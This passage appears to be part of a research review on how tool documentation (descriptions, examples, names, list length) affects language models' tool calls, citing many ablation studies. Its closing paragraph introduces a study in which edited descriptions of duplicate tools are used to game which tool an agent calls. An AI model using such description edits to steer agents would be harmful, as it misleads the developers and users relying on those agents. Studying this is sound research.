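Testers can address most of these problems without deciding what a model needs to know. Each of these changes follows a mechanical rule or uses a text that already exists:

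| Change | What it would help to test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last *n* words | Whether the amount of text matters, or which part it is | The end may contain little of use |
| Delete sentences at random | Whether success depends on the statement a task needs | Some sentences make no sense without others |
| Substitute another tool's manual of equal length | Whether any manual would have helped | Related tools share conventions |
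| Shuffle the sentences | Whether the order of the text matters | Results vary from one order to another |
| Use older released versions | Whether scores follow accuracy | The model may remember the old version |

The simplest check on the original result is to keep the last *n* words of a manual. For Google's manual, this would remove the synopsis and examples but keep explanations of flags. If the last 600 words helped as much as the first 600, the amount of text would matter more than the examples. If they helped much less, length would be a poor proxy for thoroughness.

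Random deletion would be more informative because it produces many versions of the same length, some with the statement that a question depends on and some without it. Comparing them separates the effect of that statement from the effect of length. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, made this kind of comparison with hand-built descriptions. They asked models for the names and values of five settings that could be learned only from a description, which included one, three or all five of them. The models got exactly one, three and five right. Scores can therefore closely track how complete a description is. But looking up a value requires little comprehension, so questions about real manuals would also have to require applying a rule.

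Another tool's manual would serve as the irrelevant text, but the manual of a related tool could still help the model. Chettupalli and Dingari conclude that a control must come from an unrelated activity to be sure of giving no help. Their placebo was news-writing advice, and one of their graded rules required the word "over". The model Nemotron used "over" as required in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo, compared with 1 without it. The manual of a neighbouring LLM-Cloud command would likewise reveal the `llmcloud` prefix and the use of `make`. Comparing the effect of that manual with the effect of one from an unrelated program would indicate how much a model gains just from learning the toolkit's conventions.

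An unrelated manual can also do harm. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) used other tools' documentation as filler in the index a search engine uses to find tools. With the filler, the share of searches that placed a suitable tool in the top five fell by 9.3 percentage points on one dataset. Much of the filler had to repeat text to reach the required length, and anyone using a short manual to match the length of a long one would have the same problem.

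Shuffling keeps every statement but changes their order. A model that uses individual statements should perform almost as well, unless it needs the order to tell which explanation belongs to which flag. A tester could avoid that problem by shuffling whole flag entries. Order will probably have some effect even then. In *The Order Effect* (2025), shuffling the input changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on judging whether two sentences mean the same. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) reordered sentences that did not depend on one another, which left the meaning of the passage intact, and still found a limited effect. Averaging over several random orders would make the result less dependent on any one of them.

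Using an older version is the only one of the five options that varies the manual's accuracy. An undated older copy of Google's manual, *gcloud compute instances create*, lacks several flags that the 2026 version lists, including `--availability-domain` and `--boot-disk-interface`. If a command's behavior has also changed, the old manual will be wrong about the current tool. Nobody has to invent these errors, because a developer with outdated documentation would encounter the same ones.

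A model that does well with an old manual might be relying on memory, because it may have learned the old version in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on programming libraries that had changed. Models adopted the change in 74.64% of cases when given a short description of it, and in 92.87% when given full documentation. Even with the documentation, only 66.36% of the programs ran. Changes to existing functions were the hardest, and models often kept outdated parameters.

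### Longer documentation and newer models

The drop after 600 words does not seem to occur in newer models at that length. The closest evidence comes from Arman and Molybog, who compared a 38-word description with a 664-word one that stated the same five facts. Three models, including the small Gemma 3 4B, succeeded in all eight attempts with either description and in none without a description.

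In a harder test, missing information caused failures that at first seemed to come from length. The test used 28 settings with similar names, such as `max_retries` and `max_retry_delay`, and checked ten of them. The models succeeded every time with a compact list and never with a long description that explained the settings without giving their exact names. When Arman and Molybog added the names to the long description, still buried in filler, the models again succeeded every time.

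These texts were constructed, not taken from real manuals, and findings on much longer inputs conflict. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between a problem's facts and its question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. With 7,500 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics problems fell by 7 points, while Gemini's rose by 7.7. All these models are now old.

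*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this explanation. In a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler did not lower accuracy when the task was to look up values. Accuracy fell when the added text was statements in the same format as the one the model needed. The paper also challenges an experiment in which Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the filler and still found a loss. At 32,000 tokens, blocking the filler lowered the small model's accuracy by 46 points, but leaving it visible did not lower accuracy, so the loss Du and colleagues found may come from the blocking. The disagreement is not settled, because looking up a value is easier than solving a problem.

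Another possible explanation for the fall after 600 words is competing text. A longer cut of a cloud manual adds dozens of flags with similar names, or the manuals of similar commands, and the older models may have confused them.

The effect of length also differs between models. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested written skills for web development against irrelevant text of equal length. The irrelevant text lowered Claude Sonnet's score by 3.3 points and Qwen's by 3.5, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek. Small losses may grow over longer tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), GPT 5.4 edited documents over 20 interactions, and the damage grew as the documents went from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. However, editing a document is a different task from reading a manual, and a longer document gives a model more to damage.

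### Long lists of tools

Many deployed models work with long lists of briefly documented tools more often than with one long manual. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites several studies in which accuracy fell as such lists grew. Small models still show the effect. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120.

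Larger models can often handle long tool lists until the schemas no longer fit in the context window. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 between 50 and 300 tools, and accuracy was about 77% with either complete or compressed schemas. At about 494 tools, the complete schemas exceeded the model's 200,000-token limit and accuracy fell to zero. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) found the same pattern with a Qwen model, which completed nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools. The schemas for 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens per turn, and those for 2,000 tools did not fit.

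Performance also depends on what the other tools do. Huang found that a defect in one tool's documentation lowered performance by about the same amount whether the tool appeared alone or with four or nine others. Those tools were deliberately unlike one another. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark in earth science, a model scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six. Many of the added tools offered similar analyses based on different assumptions. The score did not fall steadily as the list grew, which suggests that the number of tools was not the only cause.

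Shortening the list can also remove something useful. *TRACER* (2026) selects a few tools for each step of a task. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's accuracy in choosing the right tool was 4.7 points higher with five selected tools than with all 128. On a banking benchmark, the model scored at least 3.4 points higher with the full list.

Some of the apparent drop in performance with long tool lists comes from the harness. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of model and harness settings on fixed tasks. The success rate fell by 12.3 points when the number of visible schemas grew from 8 to 128. The harness limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which for some models included reasoning text. Of the 411 runs with 128 schemas that hit this limit, 391 ended before the model had called any tool. A grader that recorded the first missing step would have counted those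 391 runs as tool-selection failures.

The researchers raised the limit sixteenfold in the six combinations that hit it most often, and the loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. Eight other combinations never hit the limit, and their scores changed by at most 2.8 points. But the limit does not explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although it hit the limit in only 0.7% of its runs with 128 schemas.

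Accurate, thorough documentation may not help a model that already has the same information. Arman and Molybog asked models to fix software problems with and without a description of the relevant file. When they withheld the file, detailed descriptions raised the average share of tests passed from 8% to 71%. When the model could read the file, descriptions brought no clear gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of 15 problems with no description, 8 with one of about 80 words and 4 with a full one. The researchers think that a full description leads a model to rewrite a file that needs only a small repair. Fifteen problems is a very small sample, though. In a larger test, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 problems without a description and 29 with a short one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

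## Removing one part of the documentation at a time

Hsieh and colleagues cut several kinds of text at once when they shortened the manuals, so they could not tell from a lower score which kind the models had needed. In an ablation, researchers remove one component, keep the rest and measure how the score changes. They have tried this with descriptions, parameter lists, examples and many smaller kinds of information, and their results conflict most over examples.

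### Names and types without descriptions

The simplest ablation removes all the prose. In *ToolTalk*, Farn and Shin (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as assistants with 28 tools for email, calendars, alarms and similar jobs. They then deleted every description of a tool or parameter and kept only the names and parameter types. The benchmark has 28 easy conversations that need one call each and 50 hard ones that need at least three. A model succeeds in a conversation only if it makes every required call and takes no wrong action, such as messaging the wrong person.

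| | With descriptions | Without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, easy | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| GPT-4, easy | 26 of 28 (92.8%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| GPT-3.5, hard | 13 of 50 (26%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| GPT-4, hard | 25 of 50 (50%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

On the easy set, GPT-3.5 succeeded on one fewer conversation and GPT-4 on two fewer. A model can guess most of what it needs for a single call from names like `DeleteAlarm` and `CurrentWeather`.

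The losses on the hard set are larger, but whether they exceed chance depends on how many conversations changed in each direction, which the paper does not report. If GPT-4 lost eight successes and gained none, chance would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it lost twelve and gained four, chance would do so about 8% of the time.

Farn and Shin also found that, without descriptions, both models tended to write arguments in the wrong format, receive an error, repeat the same format and give up, so they never made the remaining calls. The automatic error count classified many of these failures as "faulty planning", whose share of GPT-4's failed turns rose from 42% to 60%. The models may often have lacked only a simple formatting detail, such as the need to write 2 PM as "14:00".

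The share of GPT-4's actions that were wrong fell from 25.1% to 13.0% on the hard set. Farn and Shin suggest that this apparent improvement occurred because fewer calls of any kind ran successfully, so the model had fewer chances to do harm.

### Seventeen kinds of information

Changing one kind of information at a time, as *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did, can show which part of the documentation matters, whereas removing everything cannot. The paper mainly presents a program that rewrites documentation, but it starts by studying what existing documentation contains. The researchers went through 24,955 tools from 14 datasets and identified 17 kinds of information, which they call fields. Only the tool's name and a statement of its function appear in all 14. Parameter names and types appear in 13, and usage examples in four. Only two datasets include usage guidance, and two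 include constraints on when a tool may be called.

To measure the fields' effects, Lu and colleagues used a simulated office with 26 tools, which Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *WorkBench*, had built to test workplace agents. A task might be to cancel a meeting or plot website traffic, and the grader checks whether the office's databases end up in the correct state. If the tools' documentation already had a field, Lu and colleagues removed it. If not, they wrote it and added it. They made three comparisons:

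- GPT-4o on different kinds of office work.
- GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data analysis.
- Two agent designs on data analysis, both using GPT-4o. In one, a single agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls (a design known as ReAct). In the other, several agents work together.

Adding or removing one field changed the success rate by an average of 6.34 percentage points, up or down. Only six of the 17 fields had an effect in the same direction across data analysis, email and calendar tasks. For example, removing the task domain lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.75 to 13.75 points, and adding constraints on calls raised it by 0.75 to 11.25. But marking which parameters are required raised the score by 2.50 points in data analysis and lowered it by 5.61 in email.

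Removing any one of 12 of the 17 fields raised some models' scores and lowered others'. For example, removing the label for optional parameters lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Haiku's by 7.5 points. Changing the agent design also reversed the effects of removing several fields, including the statement of what a tool does. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single version of the documentation suits every model and task.

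### How much of the variation could be noise

That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. If no field had any effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, the probability that three independent changes had the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. On average, 12.75 of the 17 fields would then differ in direction between the three models, and Lu and colleagues found 12. Across the three kinds of work, an average of 4.25 fields would have the same direction by chance, and six did. Chance would produce six or more about a quarter of the time. The directions alone are therefore no evidence that the fields matter, or that different models need different fields.

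The size of the changes is harder to attribute to chance. Lu and colleagues do not state how many tasks they used for each kind of work, but the original WorkBench has 120 analytics tasks. If a share *f* of *n* tasks changes outcome between two identical runs, and each task changes independently, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about

√(f ÷ n)

If a tenth of 120 tasks change outcome between identical runs, the standard deviation of the change in score is 2.9 points, and the average size of the change is about 2.3 points. For that average to reach 6.34 points, about three-quarters of the tasks would have to change outcome, compared with about half if each outcome were decided by a coin toss.

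But the tasks are not independent. Styles and colleagues made ten tasks from each template by changing details such as names and dates, so the 120 analytics tasks come from only 12 templates. If a model happens to pass all ten tasks from one template in one run and fail them all in the next, its score changes by 8.3 points, which is more than the average effect of removing a field.

A fault in the scoring could have made such swings more likely. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found 56 charting tasks in which the original grader rejected a chart that ended on the current day instead of the last day with data. The two charts were identical, but their filenames included different end dates. If Lu and colleagues used the original grader, any edit that changed the end date the model chose could have changed the score without making the charts better or worse.

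The added fields could also have contained information that was unusually helpful for the test, because the researchers wrote them using the original documentation and material such as the tools' code and the correct outcomes of tasks. Fields that the tools' developers wrote and the researchers removed would not have had this advantage.

Some of the effects are probably real, but one comparison per field is not enough to tell which. The paper reports repeated runs for its rewriting program but not for this study. Testing the unchanged documentation several times would have shown how much scores vary between identical runs.

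The best models also score so high that no documentation field could help them much. On the corrected benchmark, Styles and Miller measured success rates of 69.0% for GPT-4o, 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5. They caution that the tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have memorized some of them.

### Example code for less common libraries

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* found the largest effect of any single component. It tested models on 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries, each documented with a description, a parameter list and an example. The models saw a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to write the missing line that called the function.

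In the main ablation, the researchers deleted one component at a time from every function's documentation, and a keyword search then retrieved five of the shortened documents for each task. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, deleting the examples lowered the share of tasks solved from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. Deleting the descriptions had little effect on most models. Deleting the parameter lists slightly raised some scores, perhaps because the lists distracted the models from more useful text.

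The search is one of two features of this test that exaggerate the value of examples. It found the right document less than a third of the time once the examples were gone. When the researchers supplied the right document directly, deleting the example lowered Qwen's results by less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

The researchers made each task from the example in the function's own documentation. They removed the line that called the function and asked the model to restore it, but left the complete example in the documentation. A model could therefore find the answer by matching the surrounding code and copying the next line. Deleting the example removed both the answer and a demonstration of how to use the function.

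The researchers also introduced errors by adding "func_" to the function's name, replacing the name with a synonym, inventing an extra parameter or renaming the existing ones. The errors in names appeared in either the prose or the example, so the other part still had the correct name. Most of these changes lowered scores by less than 15% of their original value. The exception was adding "func_" in the example, which lowered the scores of two of the four models by 37%. Those models seem to have copied the name from the example even though the prose had the correct one.

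### Examples that do not contain the answer

A smaller experiment in the same paper used documentation examples that differed from the task, so they didn't give away the answer. It covered 133 functions from the Ivy library that each had more than one example. The researchers supplied the correct function's documentation and tested its parts separately. In this table, "prose" means the description and parameter list, and the figures are the percentages of tasks solved.

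| | No documentation | Prose only | Example only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6 | 82.7 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4 | 78.2 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9 | 83.5 | 74.4 | 85.0 |

Here the prose helped every model more than the example did. An example still helped a model that had no other documentation, but adding one to the prose lowered the scores of four of the five models. The two smaller coding models lost 10.5 and 12.0 points. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, gained 1.5 points, a difference of only two tasks. It was the only model trained to reason at length before answering, and its written reasoning showed it adapting examples to new tasks.

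In one task, the documentation's example misled Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which copied the padding option `'VALID'` from it when the task required `'SAME'`. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, the model chose correctly. With the new examples, it also stopped writing a parameter's name where the function accepted only its value, a rule already in the description.

The table also shows a weakness of removing one part at a time. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the example raised the score by 21.8 points by itself but lowered it by 0.8 points when the prose was already there. The example and the prose could each supply much of what the model needed, so removing one made little difference while the other remained. Someone who tested only the full documentation and the version without the example would wrongly conclude that the example was useless.

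Researchers can detect this overlap by testing all four combinations. If S₀ is the score with neither part, S_P with prose only, S_E with an example only and S_PE with both, then

overlap = (S_P − S₀) + (S_E − S₀) − (S_PE − S₀)

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the overlap is 28.6 + 21.8 − 27.9, or 22.5 points. A positive value means the two parts together add less than the sum of their separate effects. They may contain the same information, one may interfere with the other, or the score may be approaching its maximum.

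### Removing examples from Model Context Protocol tools

Hasan and colleagues also found little use for examples, this time with agents completing multi-step tasks. An AI model had rewritten the tools' descriptions to include each tool's purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, parameter explanations, and examples. The researchers then removed the examples, or kept only the purpose and one other component. They tested five combinations of model and task type.

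| | Full description | Without examples | Purpose and guidelines | Purpose and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (GPT-4.1) | 57.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Navigation (GPT-4.1) | 31.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Code repositories (Qwen3-Coder) | 18.2% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3D design (Qwen3-Coder) | 21.1% | 21.1% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| Web search (GLM-4.5) | 18.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

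Hasan and colleagues compared the full description, the version without examples and the best shorter version. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the five pairings (p > 0.20). They concluded that removing examples does not significantly reduce performance.

This result does not rule out moderate harm, because the five sets had only 19 to 55 tasks each. Altogether, the agents solved 57 of 192 tasks with the full descriptions and 52 without examples, a drop of 2.6 percentage points. Switching from the full descriptions to the best shorter versions changed the outcome of 26 tasks. If removing the examples changed a similar number, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 3.

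The finance result shows how a stated rule could help more than an example. The guidelines for a tool that retrieves share prices included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, the same kind of rule as the one for `count_visits`. Hasan and colleagues think such instructions explain why descriptions with only the purpose and guidelines did best in finance. They also found a confusing sentence in the same tool's limitations, which may have weakened the full description. But the two versions differed by only four tasks out of 40, and the researchers looked for an explanation after seeing the scores.

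### Why the results on examples differ

The two papers' findings are compatible because their examples related differently to the tasks and to the rest of the documentation. In the main library experiments, an example contained the answer to the task. Hasan and colleagues created their examples by writing separate requests for each tool and recording what happened, so a model could not copy the answer to a test task from them.

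The descriptions' other components could also have included what the examples showed. The AI model that rewrote the descriptions was given records of the example calls while it prepared the final guidelines and limitations. One call requested share prices with the same start and end date and returned nothing. A guideline to set a later end date captures the lesson from that failure, and it stayed in the description when the researchers removed the example. An ablation of one part can miss this kind of overlap.

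The tasks also differed in whether a model could correct its mistakes. In the library tests, a model wrote one answer and could not run it. In Hasan and colleagues' tests, an agent could see a tool's response and try again, so it could learn the right format from an error instead of an example. The older models tested in ToolTalk also received error messages but often repeated the same mistake.

The experiment with Ivy supports this explanation. When the example no longer contained the answer and the prose remained, removing the example did little harm or even helped, as in Hasan and colleagues' tests. A developer whose documentation leaves out a date format could still help a model by adding an example that shows it, as the four extra examples helped Qwen.

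### Explanations and examples in a grammar book

Translation researchers have separated examples from explanations more completely. Earlier work showed that a model could translate to and from Kalamang, a language missing from its training data, after reading a 500-page grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues asked whether the model had learned from the book's grammatical explanations or from its translated example sentences.

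They split the book into about 18,000 words of translated examples and 81,000 words of explanation, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations of 100 sentences with ChrF++, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the characters and words of a translation match those of a reference translation.

| | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No book | 11.0 | 12.7 |
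| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points in one translation direction and did not raise it in the other. The explanations helped on their own, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the Kalamang words they contained. Across their prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, which could explain the whole book's small advantage. A prompt with only about 800 words of examples, chosen to match the words in each sentence, scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, better than the whole book.

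The results for Nepali and Guarani, which the model had probably seen in training, were similar. The examples generally did as well as the whole book or better. For Guarani, the model scored lower with the whole book than without any help.

These results show that a model can gain a lot from a reference book while making little use of its explanations, though the explanations may still have helped. Vocabulary could explain the pattern without being the only cause, and ChrF++ gives considerable credit for the right word with the wrong ending, so it may miss some improvements in grammar.

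Aycock and colleagues therefore tried tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model labelled the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word. It labelled 40.1% of the parts correctly with the whole book, 45.4% with only the examples and 21.0% with only the explanations. Adding a structured list of grammatical features, such as word order, to the examples raised the result to 46.1%. With this combination, the model was also best at telling real sentences from scrambled ones, scoring up to 3 points higher than with examples alone. They conclude that models can use grammatical information if its form and the task suit it, but the gains were small.

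Tool documentation differs from a grammar book in ways that favour explanations. Translating a sentence requires many words and many interacting rules, and this book was written for linguists rather than learners. A tool call may depend on one short rule, such as where a date range ends, and a sentence can state that rule completely. The Ivy results fit this, since prose helped more than an example did. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also an old model, and current models may not share its difficulty with long explanations.

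### When using an example is imitation

Copying from an example is sometimes correct. If a tool needs dates in the form 2026-03-01, a model should copy that form for every date. Copying is evidence of mere imitation when the model also keeps details that the new task requires it to change.

In WorkBench, the email tool's documentation used `name@example.com` as an example address. GPT-4 often invented addresses following this pattern instead of using another tool to look up the correct one. Styles and Miller report that newer models have almost stopped doing this, although GPT-5.5 did it once. The models still had to provide an email address, as in the example, but they needed to recognise that the example address was only a placeholder.

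It is less clear why the model chose `'SAME'` after seeing two examples of each padding option. It may have understood what the options do, or it may have copied the example that looked most like the task. A better test would require an option that the description explains but no example uses.

A model can also draw inferences from an example instead of only copying it. The January example for `count_visits` has a start date of 1 January and an end date of 1 February, but no accompanying request. If the tester deletes the sentence about end dates, a model has to infer that the example is probably meant to count visits in January, and that the range therefore excludes its last date. If the model enters 15 March as the end date for a question about 10 to 14 March, it may have worked out the rule from the example.

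To check, the tester would ask the same question with both the rule and the example removed. A model that still enters 15 March probably handles date ranges this way by default. If it enters 15 March only when the example is present, and follows the same convention for single days and ranges that cross New Year, it has applied what the example implies to cases it could not copy.

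## Changing names and wording while the content stays the same

Removing part of the documentation can take away information that the model needs. Other experiments change only the names or wording and keep the stated content the same, which should make little difference to a model that relies on that content. But a new name may reasonably change the model's calls, because names can also contain useful information.

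### Random strings in place of names

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) investigated why small models trained to call tools did well on some tests and badly on others. xLAM-7B-fc beat Granite-20B-FunctionCalling on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), 79.4 to 76.6, but lost to it on the Nexus Raven test, 57.5 to 75.1. The researchers attributed this inconsistency to the models' reliance on names. If a model learned in training that a parameter called `timeout` takes a whole number of seconds, it may still write a whole number when a new tool's description asks for text such as "10s".

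To test this, the researchers took a smaller model from the same series, xLAM-1B-fc, and replaced the function and parameter names in the Seal-Tools test with random strings. The model's score fell sharply, although the researchers said the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Hsieh and colleagues had also renamed commands the year before, but their new names were readable.

To keep the model from relying on names, the researchers replaced the function and parameter names in the training examples with random strings and made the same replacements in the correct answers. They also randomized the parameters' default values and stated them in the descriptions. The model had to learn to match requests with descriptions because it could no longer succeed by remembering what a name usually meant. The resulting model, Hammer, lost much less performance than xLAM-1B-fc when the names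 in the test were replaced with random strings.

If the descriptions had lacked something essential, Hammer should have failed too. The drop in performance of the smaller model, xLAM, therefore seems to reflect what it had learned to rely on more than any gap in the descriptions.

The masking's effect on ordinary performance is harder to determine. The 7-billion-parameter Hammer averaged 76.2 on five tests of choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B-fc. But Lin and colleagues also added 7,500 training examples in which no available tool suited the request, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

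### Numbered names in a database benchmark

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) tested larger models with less unusual replacements. They turned questions about databases into tool-use tasks in three versions. SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as `filter_data`, and the model specifies the column of data in an argument. SEL-BIRD has a separate tool for each column. REST-BIRD has tools so specific that one call answers the whole question. They then renamed every function to `func_` plus a number and replaced the argument names with similar placeholders.

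| | SLOT-BIRD | SEL-BIRD | REST-BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools offered per question | 7 | 49 | 125 |
| Calls needed per question | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Tasks completed with normal names | 6–15% | 5–17% | 32–50% |
| Tasks completed with numbered names | Nearly zero | Nearly zero | About 3% fewer |

The ranges cover agents built on four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Success on SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD fell almost to zero, but it was low to begin with, so the drop was at most 17 percentage points.

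Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are detailed in REST-BIRD and generic in the other two versions. For example, a REST-BIRD tool whose name begins with `get_free_meal_count_ratio` has the description "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". Replacing this name removes almost no information because the description repeats it. The small loss on REST-BIRD shows that agents could find the right tool among more than a hundred from its description alone, at least when the description closely matched the question's wording.

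The greater number of calls cannot explain the collapse by itself. If renaming lowered completion on REST-BIRD from 50% to 47%, each call became about 6% less likely to succeed. Three calls in a row would then be about 17% less likely to all succeed, which would lower a score of 15% to about 12%.

Renaming can also introduce errors into text that is supposed to stay the same. The description of `sort_data` in SLOT-BIRD refers to the parameter `key_name`. If the parameter becomes `ARG_2` but the description still mentions `key_name`, the documentation contradicts itself. A tester has to change every mention of a name. Otherwise, a drop in the score may come from this contradiction.

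### Names in program code

Program code allows a cleaner test, because a program's output does not depend on the names of its variables and functions. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), four models predicted the output of 37 fairly complex programs from ClassEval, a collection of realistic code, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest solutions. The researchers renamed everything in four ways, using plain placeholders (`var1`), strings of look-alike characters (such as the letter l and the digit 1), terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, and false names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

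The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged here over the four models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick).

| | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Unrelated terms | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval | 85.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 90.4 | 83.5 | 76.3 | 81.1 | 87.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered the average scores, although the programs still did the same thing. The effect varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench, placeholders lowered Llama's score by 14.9 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.7. On ClassEval, Llama did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

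Look-alike strings did more harm on average than false names in both collections. If the models had relied mainly on what the names meant, false names should have done more harm. A model has to keep track of which variable is which, and strings such as `l1l1` and `ll11` make that difficult even for a reader who ignores meaning. Random strings in a tool's documentation may cause similar difficulty, so part of the drop in performance in such a test could come from replacements that are hard to keep track of.

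Some of the loss involved memory. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. With the original names, GPT-4o did this for 13 of the LiveCodeBench programs, compared with 5 when look-alike strings replaced them and 2 when false names did. For Llama the counts were 9, 5 and 3. The familiar names seem to have helped these two models recall an answer from training, although Qwen and DeepSeek showed little or no sign of this on LiveCodeBench.

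The models also summarised the code, and GPT-4o graded the summaries. GPT-4o's own summaries of whole ClassEval programs scored 87.3 out of 100 before renaming and 58.7 after. In one case, it recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the renaming it only described the code line by line. Its score for contest solutions fell by only 3.3 points. Names in contest code are typically about two characters long, so they gave the model little information even before the renaming.

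The summaries and the output predictions need different interpretations, because a name like `MinesweeperGame` is evidence of what a program is for but not of what it will print. A human reader would also use the name to work out the program's purpose.

### A model's tool choice before it writes the name

Researchers can also look inside the model to find out what its choice of tool depends on. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model writes a tool's name. The hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

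For each tool, they took two or three requests that call for it and averaged the hidden states. This average is the tool's vector, *v*. To push the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added a fraction of the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state *h* for a new request:

h ← h + 0.7 (v_b − v_a)

The method required no training, and the model wrote the rest of its answer as usual. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, it switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of the 210 ordered pairs that 15 tools allow. A random change of the same size switched at most three pairs in the three models the researchers examined most closely.

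The researchers then compared readable names with the anonymous labels `tool_00` to `tool_14`, keeping the descriptions and parameter lists the same. In seven models, steering switched 187 to 209 of the 210 pairs when the tools had readable names and at most 2 when they had anonymous labels.

The models' accuracy without steering shows that their choices did not depend almost entirely on names. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool every time under either set of names, so they did not need informative names, at least to choose from this short list of clearly different tools. Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80% without informative names, and its base version, which had no instruction training, fell from 73% to 47%.

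Wu and colleagues note that steering probably failed because they changed the hidden state only once, at the last layer, which can affect only the first token the model writes. All the anonymous labels start with the same token, `tool_`, so steering could not affect the number that followed. The same problem occurred with readable names. Four tools in the main test had names beginning with `get_`, and steering never switched a call from one of them to another in any of the eight models.

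The researchers also shuffled the readable names, so that a tool's name no longer matched its description. For example, the weather tool might now be called `translate`. Steering with a vector built from weather requests could then make the model write either `get_weather`, the name a reader would expect, or `translate`, the name now printed beside the weather tool's description. In five of the seven models, steering produced the printed name. Those models seem to have matched names to functions using the list they were given, which is closer to reading than to recall.

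There is also some evidence that the vectors contain more than the tool's name. The researchers built vectors using the original names, then replaced the names with synonyms, such as `mail` for `send_email`. At a middle layer of Gemma 3 4B, the old vectors still switched calls to the renamed tool in 44 of 210 pairs, compared with 2 for a random change. Nearly all of this effect remained after the researchers removed the part of each vector that directly promotes the old and new names. But vectors rebuilt with the new names switched 126 pairs, and for Qwen 3 4B the old vectors switched only 13. Synonyms also share a meaning with the original names, so even the switches made by the old vectors do not prove that a vector represents what the tool does.

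A tool's vector might represent the topic of the request more than anything the model read about the tool. On BFCL, a small text-comparison program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the hidden state.

### Descriptions that advertise a tool

Wording can affect which tool a model chooses even when both tools do the same thing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took BFCL questions that needed one tool and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. The two versions had the same function and parameters, and their names differed only in a final digit. They counted how often a model called each version with correct arguments.

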